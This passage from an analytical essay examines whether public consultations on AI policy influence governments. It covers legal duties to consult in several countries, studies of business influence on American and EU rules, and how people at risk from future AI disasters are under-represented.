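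| Giving cover | Proof that ministers decided before they read the responses | Ministers with a firm early view can still change it |

Colombia's science ministry asked for comments on a draft AI roadmap from 29 January to 6 February 2024, received 73 responses and published the final version six days after comments closed. It told Aaronson and Moreno (2025) that its staff had analysed the comments and used the relevant ones. The speed proves little, because six days is long enough to read 73 responses. Their paper *Lost in Translation*, which compares three countries, gives better evidence that the consultation made little difference. It found that the final version kept the draft's structure and content and didn't indicate what had changed because of the comments.

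### Why agreement does not prove influence

In 2015, the head of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) told the Senate that 87.1% of more than a million comments supported a proposed rule on protecting waterways. The agency finalised the rule soon afterwards, but it had proposed the rule itself and might have finalised it without any comments.

To show that a submission influenced policy, a researcher has to estimate what would have happened without it. A minister and a respondent may both be reacting to the same scandal, or the respondent may have read the minister's speeches and asked for something already planned. A researcher can also miss influence when a proposal survives unchanged, because supportive comments may have helped officials resist a company that wanted to weaken it.

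The most convincing evidence that a response changed policy would be an unusual request that was absent from the consultation paper, came from one respondent, and appeared in the next draft with a reason that cited the submission. Even then, the citation may be a courtesy. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) describes Love's study of 854 American rules from 2017 to 2023. In about two-thirds of cases where an agency cited a comment, it made no related change to the binding text. Love argues that agencies cite comments partly to build a record that will stand up in court.

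### What the law requires

Governments have quite different legal duties to consult and to answer what people send them. British ministers have no general duty to consult, although a statute, a promise or a settled practice can create one. Once they do consult, the courts expect them to follow the Gunning principles, named after a 1985 case about school closures in the London borough of Brent:

- they must consult while the proposal is still at a formative stage
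- they must give enough reasons for people to respond intelligently
- they must allow enough time
- they must conscientiously take the responses into account.

The Supreme Court endorsed these principles in 2014. Winning a case under them may still not change the policy. In 2007, the High Court ruled that the government's decision to support new nuclear power stations was unlawful because it had not consulted properly. Ministers consulted again and the following year decided to support them.

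The principles also have limits that matter for AI. In 2023, the Court of Appeal held that they did not apply to a survey of disabled people that preceded a national strategy, because ministers were gathering information and had not yet put forward a proposal. A court might treat an early call for evidence on AI the same way. If Parliament passes an AI act, courts cannot strike it down on the grounds that ministers consulted badly.

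American agencies have a stricter duty, but only when they make rules. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency must publish most proposed rules and consider public comments on them, and the courts require it to respond to significant comments. A comment is significant only if it raises something that could matter to the decision, so an agency need not answer every message that says only "I oppose this". If the agency ignores a serious objection, a court can cancel the rule. But Yackee writes that the public's right to participate does not include a right to influence the result.

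The duty to answer comments does not extend to a request for information, because such a request contains no proposed rule. The White House could lawfully leave copyright out of the AI Action Plan, even though most of the comments were about it. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration also had no duty to answer the comments on open-weight models.

In Canada, a cabinet directive tells departments to publish most draft regulations and invite comments, but no general statute requires this. The constitution does require the government to consult Indigenous peoples before making decisions that might harm their rights. This duty could apply to approving a data centre on land that a First Nation claims, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that it does not apply to drafting legislation. No general law required officials to answer responses to the consultation on the AI strategy.

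Australia's Legislation Act 2003 requires ministers and officials who make regulations to carry out whatever consultation they consider appropriate and practicable, but a regulation is still valid if they fail to consult. The act does not cover policy papers, so the government could stop work on the AI guardrails without answering the submissions that supported them.

Strong duties to answer comments can inadvertently favour regulated firms. The Regulatory Review's *Judicially Enforced Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking Systematically Biases Results in Favor of Regulated Firms* cites a study of 90 EPA rules on toxic substances. In that study, regulated firms sent the vast majority of the detailed comments that courts required the agency to answer, and they also dominated its informal meetings.

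### Business and American rules

Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee tested in 2006 whether agencies favor businesses when responding to comments. They compared about 30 rules issued between 1994 and 2001 with almost 1,700 comments on them. Agencies tended to change their rules in the direction businesses wanted, but not in the direction other groups wanted. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, found something similar at a later stage, when the White House reviews rules before publication. Across more than 1,500 regulations, a rule was more likely to change if only business groups had lobbied, but not if only public interest groups had.

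These are correlations, and businesses may ask for things that agencies find easier to grant. *Comments that Count* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to showing cause. The researchers collected over 6,600 letters about 25 rules on how companies are run, all finalised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) between 2007 and 2023. For each important change between the proposal and the final rule, they checked which letters the SEC had cited when explaining the change, and whether the change went the way each letter had asked.

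Over 96% of letters from listed companies favoured managers, for example by asking for less oversight of their decisions. A company's letter led on average to 0.35 more net changes in its favour than an academic's letter did, or about one extra change for every three letters. The difference remained when Du and colleagues allowed for the length and sophistication of the letters. They suggest that the SEC pays more attention to companies partly because companies can afford to sue, and courts have cancelled several SEC rules after such lawsuits.

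Du and colleagues used share prices to test whether the SEC had proposed harsh rules that it always meant to soften. When the SEC published a final rule with a pro-management change and cited a company's letter in support, that company's shares fell by about 0.7% relative to the market over three days. This shows that the change surprised investors, who would not have reacted if they had expected it. It does not show that the letter caused the change, since the same company may also have met officials in private. Du and colleagues accept this and treat the letter as the visible part of a wider lobbying effort.

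### What mass campaigns achieve

Balla and colleagues examined 1,049 mass comment campaigns on 22 EPA rules and compared them with 417 comments from companies and other organisations. The agency mentioned about 80% of each kind at least once in its published responses. But it mentioned the average organisation's comment 14 times and the average campaign three times.

They then checked whether each final rule had moved in the direction requested on up to five points, such as deadlines and the number of businesses covered. The average match was 42% for organisations and 26% for campaigns, although the gap was not statistically significant in one of their three models. More than half of all comments matched on no points.

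Final policy matched requests from people who would benefit from strict rules less often than requests from the industries that would have to obey them, even under President Obama, whose officials were closer to the environmentalists. Most campaigns came from the beneficiaries and most of the detailed comments came from industry, so it is hard to tell whether the form of the comment or the sender mattered more. In the version published in 2022, Balla and colleagues conclude that legal requirements outweighed politics, because campaigns usually contain little that an agency has to consider.

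### Coalitions in Brussels

Klüver (2011), in *The contextual nature of lobbying*, studied 2,696 interest groups and 56 European Union policy issues, using software to estimate positions from the wording of consultation responses and official texts. A group's lobbying was more successful when its side was larger than the opposing side, and success also depended on how much attention the issue received. Individual groups' characteristics made no systematic difference.

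The European Commission has fewer staff than the city of Rotterdam, so it depends on outsiders for technical knowledge. In *Die Macht der Informationen* (2012), Klüver argues that the information a whole coalition supplies matters more than any one member's contribution. Bernhagen, Dür and Marshall analysed more than 100 EU issues and concluded that friendly officials help a lobbyist mainly when the lobbyist has information to offer.

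Money can still matter under Klüver's result. Ten companies opposing one charity form the larger coalition, even if each company has no more influence than the charity. The result also suggests a tactic for groups with little money. A charity worried about biased hiring software and one worried about engineered pandemics could both ask for independent testing, and would count as one larger coalition on that issue.

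### Who wanted what from Europe's AI law

The European Commission consulted on AI regulation in 2020, a year before it proposed the AI Act, and received 1,216 responses. In *AI Regulation in the European Union*, Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith (2023) analysed 505 of them, excluding private citizens, anonymous respondents and those from outside the EU. About 40% of the 505 came from businesses. Respondents rated six concerns (including safety risks, discrimination and difficulty getting compensation) and the importance of six kinds of compulsory rule.

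| Respondents | Concern about AI (1–5) | Support for strict rules (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic institutions | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| Non-governmental organisations | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Others, including trade unions | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Businesses were less worried than everyone else, and the gap was wider in countries with stronger AI industries. But even they rated compulsory rules above 4 out of 5. The AI Act now requires good data, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy in high-risk systems, all of which the Commission had listed in 2020. A charity and a company could each claim that the Commission had listened to them, though neither may have changed anything. Tallberg and colleagues measured what respondents wanted and did not claim to measure their influence.

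The answers may not be entirely sincere either. *Reproducibility is not construct validity* (2026) uses submissions from the same consultation and two later rounds. It suggests that business associations may express stronger concerns in public when they are unsure whether private contacts will work.

### Evidence and responsiveness on AI

Tran and colleagues studied 2,664 substantial comments on 40 American proposals and requests for information related to AI. At equal length, comments from universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as those from businesses, and universities cited about eight times as many research articles. This is evidence against the idea that companies dominate AI policy through superior information.

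This counts against the idea that companies overwhelm officials with technical evidence in public comments. Tran and colleagues did not trace what agencies did with the comments, so their study cannot show whether the better-sourced ones had more effect. Companies can also make their case in meetings and congressional hearings. A long list of sources can still be one-sided, because organisations sometimes cite their own work. In the study, 38 organisations of several kinds made 55% of these self-citations.

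Aaronson and Moreno studied the governments of the United States, Australia and Colombia and judged that none was truly responsive to comments on AI. That seems slightly harsh on Australia, whose officials explained how submissions had led them to set up a temporary expert group. Aaronson and Moreno also cite an OECD survey in which only 32% of people thought their government would be likely to adopt opinions expressed in a consultation.

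### Victims who cannot reply

Many of the people a future disaster might harm are alive and could reply to a consultation, but they do not know whether they will be victims, and people not yet born cannot reply.

Suppose that a rule would cost five AI companies £20 million each per year, and would cut the yearly chance of a £100 billion disaster from 3 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000 (these figures are invented). The rule would prevent an expected £200 million of losses a year, twice its cost. Spread over 60 million people, that benefit is about £3.30 each. Each company has good reason to pay lawyers to oppose the rule, while hardly anyone has reason to spend an evening supporting it. Most regulation has this problem, but here there are also no past victims to point to.

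The threat of a lawsuit makes the imbalance worse. An American company can usually challenge a rule in court as soon as it faces the cost of complying, but someone who fears a disaster that may never happen will struggle to show the concrete and imminent injury that federal courts require. If agencies listen to companies partly because companies can sue, people at risk from an unlikely catastrophe have less influence.

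The counter-claim is that these people already have rich and well-connected advocates. Open Philanthropy funds AI safety research on a large scale, and groups worried about extinction have testified to legislators. Historians of American policy have often credited advocacy groups with major changes, even though business groups are far more numerous, according to the Sunlight Foundation's *Who has a say in Washington* (2014).

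The results of consultations on AI have differed by type of consultation. Loss of control was missing from Canada's summary and barely discussed in the American report on open-weight models. But it stayed on the compulsory list of risks in Europe's code of practice, which independent experts wrote, while discrimination was dropped from that list. Safety advocates may have had too much influence on the code, or the drafters may only have been following the AI Act's definition of systemic risk.

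To find out whether policymakers give safety groups too much weight, a researcher would have to compare requests about catastrophic harms with requests about present-day harms, made by groups with similar resources and equally good evidence, and follow both through successive drafts of the same policy. Showing that safety groups have large budgets would not be enough. None of the studies described here makes that comparison. On the evidence so far, concerns about unlikely and irreversible harms have little influence when officials summarise thousands of replies by theme, and more when specialists write the text.

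A government could appoint someone to speak for people who cannot reply to a consultation. Since 2016, Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner who can advise public bodies and review their decisions but cannot overrule them. A similar official could answer an AI consultation on behalf of future victims. The official's task would be difficult because the people whom a future AI-designed medicine would save can't reply either, and they might want faster development.
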